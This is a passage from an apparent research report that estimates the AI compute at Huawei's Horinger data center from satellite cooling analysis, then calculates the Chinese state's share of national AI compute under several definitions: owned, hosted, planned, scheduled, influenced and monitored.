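The next step is to estimate how much heat the cooling units can remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database uses specifications from hundreds of cooling products, which relate a unit's capacity to its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. The formula is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. For the four buildings at Horinger, the result was 286 megawatts.

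The method can be very accurate. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated that seven towers had a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the amount implied by a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

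A building's cooling can also be larger than its computers need. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks at Horinger are occupied, because that is the reported rate for the surrounding Horinger New Area. This lowers its power estimate from 286 megawatts to about 217, of which the three working buildings account for 170. That area also contains data centers of China Mobile and other companies, and Huawei may fill its racks faster or more slowly. If Huawei's racks were full, the estimate would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

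#### From power to chips

The images can't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye took Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips start work four months after they are sold. They then inferred which models each building contains from the date it opened. Together, the three working buildings would hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The computing equipment would draw about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of processors, memory and networking.

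One 910C equals about 0.76 H100s, so the newer chips supply nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents. The older chips make up the rest. The 90% range for the whole site is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Cottier and Bye checked the result against Huawei's total sales. Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for one of the largest AI data centers in China. The check is only partial, because the chip models in the estimate came from the same sales data.

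Other researchers may struggle to repeat the work exactly. Epoch AI publishes its formulas, but FAS points out that it doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. Researchers also have less evidence beyond the images for Chinese sites than for American ones. The electrical substation is often inside a building, and the permits that would confirm the number of generators may not be online.

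### Why images can't show who assigns the jobs

Satellites can show when a cluster starts and roughly how much power it could use, but not whose program is running or who put it there. A cooling tower removes the same heat whether the chips are training a model for Huawei, answering questions for a bank or running a job from a state platform.

Outside sources often can't show who owns the chips, so Epoch AI can only guess who owns those at VNET's Ulanqab campus. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it or how they divide its capacity, because rental agreements are often secret.

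A researcher would need a state-run platform's contract with Huawei to find out whether the platform could assign jobs at Horinger. Finding out whether it actually does would also require job records showing who submitted each job and whether Huawei had to approve it. Only Huawei and the platform have these records.

### A procedure that others can repeat

The existing studies suggest a method that could give the state's share of AI compute under several definitions.

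1. **List the sites on one date.** Record each working building separately and keep planned ones apart. Save every source.
2. **Identify the owner, host and operator.** Trace the shareholders of the company that owns the chips, and record who supplies the building and who runs the machines. Add a separate entry for any state-run platform that can assign jobs. Write "unknown" if no document names anyone.
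3. **Convert everything to one unit.** EFLOPS at FP16, without sparsity, allows a comparison with the telecom operators' figures. If the source gives no precision, record the assumption.
4. **Remove duplicates.** Compare locations and buildings as well as names. Count rented chips only under their owner, and don't add a city's total to the sites inside it.
5. **Grade the confidence of each entry.** A site's location may be certain while its chip owner is a guess, so a single grade for the whole site hides the weak points.
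6. **Publish a range for each form of state direction.** Estimate the missing capacity separately for state and private owners, because researchers find them at different rates.

Epoch AI's public GPU clusters dataset has many of the fields needed to trace ownership and control. It records who owns the hardware, who uses it, how certain each entry is and whether a later phase has replaced it. It has no separate fields for who owns the building or who assigns the jobs, so readers can't use it to identify hosted or scheduled capacity.

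The range for a group of sites also depends on whether their errors are related. If four equally large sites each have an independent error of 40%, the error in their total is about 20%, because overestimates and underestimates tend to partly cancel. If all four estimates rely on the same mistaken assumption about how efficient Ascend chips are, the error in the total stays at 40%.

### The procedure applied to Horinger

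The end of June 2026 is a sensible date for the count because the telecom operators report their capacity as of then. Epoch AI's timeline for the Huawei site shows two AI buildings in operation at that point, one since June 2025 and the other since May 2026. The third started by August 18. Comparing the November estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents with a national total for June would overstate the site's share by a factor of about two.

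| Entry | Horinger on June 30, 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Working AI buildings | Two, in the West and South zones | High |
| Chip owner | Huawei | Fairly high |
| Host | Huawei, on its own campus | Fairly high |
| Operator | Probably Huawei | Medium |
| IT power | 87 megawatts | Medium |
| Chips | Mostly Ascend 910C | Medium |
| Capacity | 41,000 H100-equivalents, or 41 EFLOPS at FP16 | Medium |
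| State-run platform that can assign jobs | None known | Low |

China Mobile, China Telecom and ByteDance also have data centers at Horinger, so matching by place name alone could merge Huawei's site with one of theirs. Hohhot's official total probably includes Huawei's site, so a national list shouldn't contain both the total and the site.

Epoch AI gives a range for the 81,000 H100-equivalents but not for the earlier 41,000. Applying the same proportions to the earlier figure gives a central estimate of 41 EFLOPS for the end of June, with a range of about 18 to 71.

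The Huawei site adds 41 EFLOPS to state-owned capacity if Huawei counts as state-owned and nothing if it counts as private, so the published range should include both results. The evidence about Huawei as a company also makes this capacity count as influenced, and it counts as planned if every site in a hub qualifies. An official ceremony marked the start of land clearing in October 2023 and whole villages made way for the campus, so the authorities clearly supported the project, but that support alone would not meet the stricter test for planned capacity.

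No known document shows that a state-run platform has the right to assign jobs at the site, so nothing public places it in the scheduled category. The confidence grade is low because such a right could exist even if no known document shows it.

The entry will soon need updating. In September 2026 a local government announced the completion filing for the fourth building, and Epoch AI expects it to start operating in late December with about 23,000 H100-equivalents. If that building had its own line in the list, with an opening date, other researchers could recalculate the total for any date.

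## The state share under each definition

State bodies and state-controlled companies own roughly 11% of the AI compute in mainland China, and they own or host roughly 37%. Both figures are for the end of June 2026 and have wide margins of error. Nobody seems to have published such shares before, so every percentage below is a new calculation unless attributed to a source.

The main denominator is the official total of 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026, which China Daily reports. The second is the independent total of about 2,300 EFLOPS, which is a projection from the end of 2025. All calculations assume FP16.

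### Owned: the three operators

China Mobile's 112.7 EFLOPS is 5.2% of the official total, China Telecom's own 70.8 EFLOPS is 3.2%, and China Unicom's 45 EFLOPS is 2.1%. These shares add up to 10.5%, which is more than the three companies own because China Mobile's figure includes chips it rents.

If China Mobile owned 33 to 61 EFLOPS, the three operators owned 149 to 177 EFLOPS, or 6.8 to 8.1% of the total. China Unicom's capacity may also include rented chips, since 新华网's *中国联通上半年营业收入2014亿元* (2026) gives only one figure for its "total scale". If China Unicom owned 54% of its capacity, as China Mobile did in mid-2025, the operators' share would fall by about one percentage point.

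The table repeats the calculation for earlier dates. The June 2025 figures come from Wallstreetcn and China Telecom. China Telecom's annual report gives 91 EFLOPS of owned and accessed capacity for December.

| The three operators together | June 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | 106 EFLOPS | Unknown | 149 to 177 EFLOPS |
| Share of official total | 13.5% | Unknown | 6.8 to 8.1% |
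| Owned, plus China Mobile's rented chips | 134 EFLOPS | 184 EFLOPS | 229 EFLOPS |
| Share of official total | 17.0% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Share of independent total | About 10% | About 10% | About 10% |
| Owned, rented and accessed | 168 EFLOPS | 229 EFLOPS | 277 EFLOPS |
| Share of official total | 21.4% | 14.4% | 12.7% |

The operators' share fell sharply in a year, according to official figures. Most of the fall came in the second half of 2025, when the official total doubled, probably in large part because officials counted more of the chips already in the country. If so, the operators' true share in mid-2025 was below 17%, and most of the later fall came from the change in counting.

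The independent totals support this explanation. They are about 1,400, 1,900 and 2,300 EFLOPS for the three dates, which puts the operators' share at about 10% each time. The first and last totals assume a constant rate of chip supply, so they can't show a small change in the share, but they make it unlikely that private companies reduced it by more than a third in one year.

### Owned: cities, laboratories and other state companies

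No public list shows how much AI compute China's cities own. If 30 cities each have a 400 PFLOPS center, the size of Wuhan's, the total is 12 EFLOPS, which is a low estimate. A high estimate uses the more than 250 AI data centers that companies and governments had built or begun by June 2024. If each has about 0.56 EFLOPS, the average for the pools on Xiong'an's platform, the total is about 140 EFLOPS.

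The high estimate assumes that all those centers were finished and city-owned, though not all were, and it leaves out centers begun since. The average size is also uncertain. CAICT reports that Shenzhen's scheduling platform has gathered more than 17 EFLOPS of AI compute from over 130 pools around the country, or only about 0.13 EFLOPS each. At that size, 250 centers would have 33 EFLOPS.

The largest research site that might count toward the state share is the core of the supercomputing internet in Zhengzhou, which has 60,000 Chinese AI chips. If the state owns them and each is as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, they deliver about 45 EFLOPS. The low estimate of 5 EFLOPS leaves out Zhengzhou and is a guess at how much compute Peng Cheng Laboratory and similar institutes have.

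State banks, power companies and oil companies also run AI clusters, but no total for them seems to exist, so the range of 10 to 100 EFLOPS is a guess. At the high end, they would together have almost as much capacity as China Mobile owns and rents.

| Owner | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three operators, without China Mobile's rented chips | 149 | 162 | 177 |
| City governments and their companies | 12 | 41 | 140 |
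| State laboratories and supercomputing sites | 5 | 15 | 45 |
| Other state companies | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| Total, in EFLOPS | 176 | 250 | 462 |
| Share of 2,185 EFLOPS | 8% | 11% | 21% |

Each middle value is the geometric mean of the low and high estimates, which suits ranges where the high end is many times the low end. The total of 250 EFLOPS may still count some chips twice. For example, China Telecom helped develop the center in Huai'an and could include that center's chips in its own figure.

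These totals count all of a state-controlled company's chips, without deducting outside investors' shares, because the state parent controls the whole company.

### Hosted: a third of the power, an unknown part of the chips

The operators have a much larger share of China's data center capacity, which they rent out to others, than of its chips. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that the operators hold a third of this capacity, or about 8 of more than 24 gigawatts.

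The companies' own figures roughly agree. China Telecom had 3.2 gigawatts of rack power at the end of 2025, and the cabinets that China Unicom (2026) reports add up to about 2.9. China Mobile's operating power has to be estimated from its revenue. Its data centers earned 19.0 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, while China Telecom's comparable business earned about 20.1 billion, up 9.3% from 18.4 billion a year earlier. If both companies earn the same amount per gigawatt, China Mobile has about 3.0 gigawatts, and the three operators together have about 9.1.

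These figures leave out the nearly 8 gigawatts of "total power capacity" that China Telecom also reports and the 7 gigawatts that China Mobile has under contract. Using them would raise the operators' total to almost 18 gigawatts, or three quarters of the national estimate, but that total would mix operating power with contracted power and probably with unfinished sites.

#### From power to AI compute

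Most data center power doesn't go to AI chips. At the ratio of Huawei's Horinger site, about 2.1 megawatts per EFLOPS, all 2,185 EFLOPS of China's AI compute would need only 4.6 gigawatts for computing equipment. The operators' racks could supply that much, so rack power doesn't give a useful upper limit on the hosted share.

If AI chips are as common per megawatt in the operators' buildings as elsewhere, the operators house a third of the country's AI compute, or 728 EFLOPS. They own 162 EFLOPS of this, and the remaining 566 EFLOPS, or 26% of the country's AI compute, belongs to others. The calculation also assumes that the operators keep all their own chips in their own buildings.

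| AI chips per megawatt in operators' buildings | Total in those buildings | Hosted for others |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many as elsewhere | 20% | 13% |
| The same | 33% | 26% |
| Twice as many | 50% | 43% |

Some evidence favors the lower half of this range. China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, said in July 2026 that the company had built more than 900 data centers with a combined capacity of nearly 8 gigawatts, according to TMTPost's *中国电信董事长柯瑞文* (2026). The average is less than 9 megawatts per data center, too little for a very large AI cluster. China Telecom lists only 16 campuses at the 100-megawatt level.

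New construction may be changing this. China Mobile's revenue from AI data centers was almost six times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, though the company doesn't give the amount.

The operators' buildings hold 728 EFLOPS in the middle case, and other state bodies own about 88 EFLOPS elsewhere. Capacity that the state owns or hosts thus totals 816 EFLOPS, or 37% of China's AI compute, with a range of 21 to 63%. This total excludes private chips in buildings that belong to cities or other state companies, for which there seem to be no figures.

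### Planned: 85% by location, unknown by effect

At the end of July 2026, more than 85% of China's AI compute was in the hubs and the three computing-electricity coordination zones. This share counts compute by location and uses the newer total of 2,450 EFLOPS. If every project with national approval counts as planned, the share is higher, because large projects need that approval wherever they are.

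No published data show how much capacity meets the stricter test, under which officials must have changed the project. Counting only Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, and not the hubs around big cities, gives 513 EFLOPS (363 plus 150), or about a fifth of the July total, but those figures may include ordinary computing and come from different dates. We also can't tell from them which companies followed a government plan and which went west for cheap electricity. The available data therefore don't support any minimum above zero for the state share under this test.

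### Scheduled: about 10%, mostly the operators' own chips

State-owned companies' platforms count as state-run, so the operators' own chips make up most of the scheduled capacity. If the three operators' scheduling systems cover all the chips the operators own, plus those China Mobile rents, the scheduled capacity is 229 EFLOPS, a 10% share. Without the rented chips, the share is about 7%.

China Telecom's accessed capacity is a doubtful addition to the state share. The company describes the 118.8 EFLOPS on Xirang as "self-owned and accessed", while National Business Daily's *中国电信2026年半年报* (2026) describes all of it as capacity the platform has taken under management. Taking a cluster under management could mean anything from collecting data on it to starting jobs on it.

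The difference can be large, as in Sichuan, where CAICT reports that China Mobile connected more than 540 PFLOPS to a regional platform. "Shallow" access let the platform identify and monitor this capacity. "Deep" access, which let the platform open and cancel services, came later and applied to China Mobile's public cloud. The joint marketplace had only a little over ten customers, so even a working connection brought in little outside work.

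The upper limit assumes that every connected chip can receive jobs and that no chip is on two platforms. The operators' 277 EFLOPS, the national platform's 117, Xiong'an's 30, Shanghai's 18 and Shenzhen's 17 add up to 459 EFLOPS, or 21% of the June total. The platform figures are from different dates, and some chips are almost certainly counted twice. CAICT credits its diagram of Shenzhen's platform to China Telecom's cloud company, so some of that platform's pools may already be in China Telecom's total.

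Very little of the scheduled capacity is known to be private. China Mobile rents roughly 52 to 80 EFLOPS, some of it perhaps from city-owned centers, and China Telecom has access to about 48 EFLOPS belonging to partners or customers. Together these make up 5 to 6% of the official total. No published contract shows that a state platform can run jobs on the chips Alibaba or ByteDance keep for their own use.

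### Influenced: from nothing documented to almost everything private

The influenced share depends almost entirely on which channel of influence counts.

- **A state shareholder with special rights in the company that owns the chips.** No known document links a golden share to a particular AI cluster, so the documented share is zero.
- **A golden share anywhere in the corporate group.** This would include all the chips of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data center capacity, so if its share of AI chips is similar, the total for the three is well above 20%.
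- **Any license, permit or instruction.** Nearly every private owner would qualify. That is everything the state doesn't own, or about 89%.

The last figure would stay near 89% even if officials stopped giving private companies instructions, as long as the companies still needed permits. It therefore doesn't measure how much influence officials use.

### Monitored: 59 to 70%

The lower figure is the national monitoring platform's share of the July 2026 total. Gao Wen gave the higher figure for the live national database, which may include ordinary computing.

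Either figure is several times the share that the state owns, so monitored capacity needs its own row in the results.

### The independent total and mixed fractions

The middle estimate of state-owned capacity, 250 EFLOPS, is still 11% of the independent total of 2,300 EFLOPS, with a range of 8 to 20%. This agreement gives only limited support to the 11% figure, because the independent total is so uncertain. If its margin of error is proportionally as wide as at the end of 2025, 250 EFLOPS could be anywhere from 7 to 19% of the true total.

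Dividing a company's reported capacity by an independent count can also produce a wrong share, even when both numbers are correct by their own rules. Suppose a state company and a private company each have chips rated at 100 EFLOPS without sparsity, and both report the higher rating with sparsity, 200 EFLOPS. The official total is 400, and the state company's share is correctly 50%. An independent researcher who counts the same chips without sparsity gets a total of 200, and dividing the state company's reported 200 by that total gives 100%.

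Chips without an 8-bit mode can cause a similar error. If Epoch AI compares their 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, as its description suggests, converting the result back to FP16 gives half the capacity their owner would report.

The counts also differ in timing. Epoch AI counts most chips when they are sold, while the operators count them once the equipment is in their data centers. In a growing market, this lag makes the state's share look slightly too small.

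If these mismatches stayed about the same over the year, they would distort the operators' share by a similar amount at each date. The flat trend using the independent totals is therefore more reliable than the 10% level.

### Checks against other estimates

There seems to be no published estimate of the public and private shares of China's AI compute. The closest is a worldwide estimate by Pilz and colleagues, who classed about 15% of AI supercomputing capacity in 2025 as public. Their public category excludes state-owned companies.

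Applied to the estimates above, their rule would count little as state compute beyond the laboratories and supercomputing sites, which have 5 to 45 EFLOPS, or 0.2 to 2% of the official total. China's compute would then look more private than the world's, largely because Chinese governments usually own computing capacity through companies.

#### Cloud market shares

State-owned companies have a large position in China's cloud market. CAICT names six main cloud providers. Three belong to the state-owned operators, and the others belong to Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. China Mobile also ranks among the top three by public cloud revenue. But cloud revenue includes storage, ordinary servers and software, and it excludes the chips that ByteDance and Tencent use for their own apps, so these figures don't establish that the state controls about half of China's AI compute.

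Revenue from AI computing is a better comparison. CAICT estimates that China's market for AI computing services exceeded 130 billion yuan in 2025. China Mobile's revenue from AI compute was 5.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 130%, so it was about 2.3 billion a year earlier. If its revenue in the second half of 2025 was between those two amounts, it earned 4.6 to 7.6 billion yuan that year. That is 3.5 to 5.8% of the market, compared with its 5.8% share of official AI compute at the end of the year. The two shares are reasonably close, although CAICT's market estimate includes 50 billion yuan of consumer services such as cloud PCs.

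Token counts suggest a much smaller state role in running finished models. AI companies measure how much their models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. CAICT gives an official national figure of more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. It also cites a People's Daily figure of more than 120 trillion a day for ByteDance's Doubao model alone. If both figures count tokens the same way, Doubao accounted for about 86% of the total and Z.ai for another 3%. The remaining 11% would have to cover Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek and all three operators.

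The two counts may not cover the same use, because ByteDance could include use inside its own apps that the national figure omits. Token counts also exclude model training, and one token can take far more computing than another. Even so, the operators' share of everyday AI use is probably below their share of the chips. CAICT found that none of the operators had published a comparable token figure.

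### The results together

| Form of state direction | Share of official total | Share of independent total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | 11% (8 to 21%) | 11% (8 to 20%) | No list of city-owned chips |
| Hosted | 26% (13 to 43%) | 26% (13 to 43%) | No data on tenants' AI chips |
| Owned or hosted | 37% (21 to 63%) | 37% (21 to 62%) | Same as for hosted |
| Planned, by location | Over 85%, July 2026 | Can't be calculated | Includes sites that planners didn't change |
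| Planned, by effect | Unknown | Unknown | No record of what companies would have built |
| Scheduled | 10% (7 to 21%) | 10% (6 to 20%) | Platform contracts aren't public |
| Influenced | 0 to about 89% | 0 to about 89% | Depends on the channel counted |
| *Monitored, not a form of direction* | *59 to 70%, July 2026* | *Can't be calculated* | *Coverage may include ordinary computing* |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some compute more than once. The two columns for hosted capacity agree because both start from the same one-third share of data center power, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

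The choice of definition changes the state share most, from 11% of AI compute if only owned capacity counts to nearly all of it if every permit counts. The density of AI chips in the operators' buildings has the next largest effect, moving the hosted share by 30 percentage points. The table ranks the assumptions behind the owned share by how far changing each one alone moves it from the middle estimate of 11%.

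| Assumption | Owned share | Difference between the ends |
|---|---|---|
| National total anywhere in the independent range | 7 to 19% | 12 points |
| Only the operators, or only other owners, use ratings with sparsity | 8 to 17% | 9 points |
| Huawei is private, or state-owned with 168 EFLOPS | 11 to 19% | 8 points |
| Cities own 12 or 140 EFLOPS | 10 to 16% | 6 points |
| Other state companies own 10 or 100 EFLOPS | 10 to 15% | 4 points |
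| The total includes capacity rented abroad, or leaves it out | 8 to 11% | 4 points |
| China Mobile's rented chips count as owned, or don't | 11 to 14% | 3 points |
| China Mobile owns 33 or 61 EFLOPS | 11 to 12% | 1 point |

The high case for sparsity assumes that the official total counts half of the country's real capacity at doubled ratings, and that the state's own figures are correct.

Huawei's 168 EFLOPS is a hypothetical figure that assumes the company kept a quarter of the total computing performance of the Ascend chips in ChinaTalk's count. The Horinger site alone, with 41 EFLOPS in June, would raise the state-owned share to 13%.

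China Mobile could remove the uncertainty in the last row by publishing its self-built capacity again, but this would narrow the estimate by only about one percentage point. A national list of city-owned centers and their working chips would narrow it by up to six percentage points.
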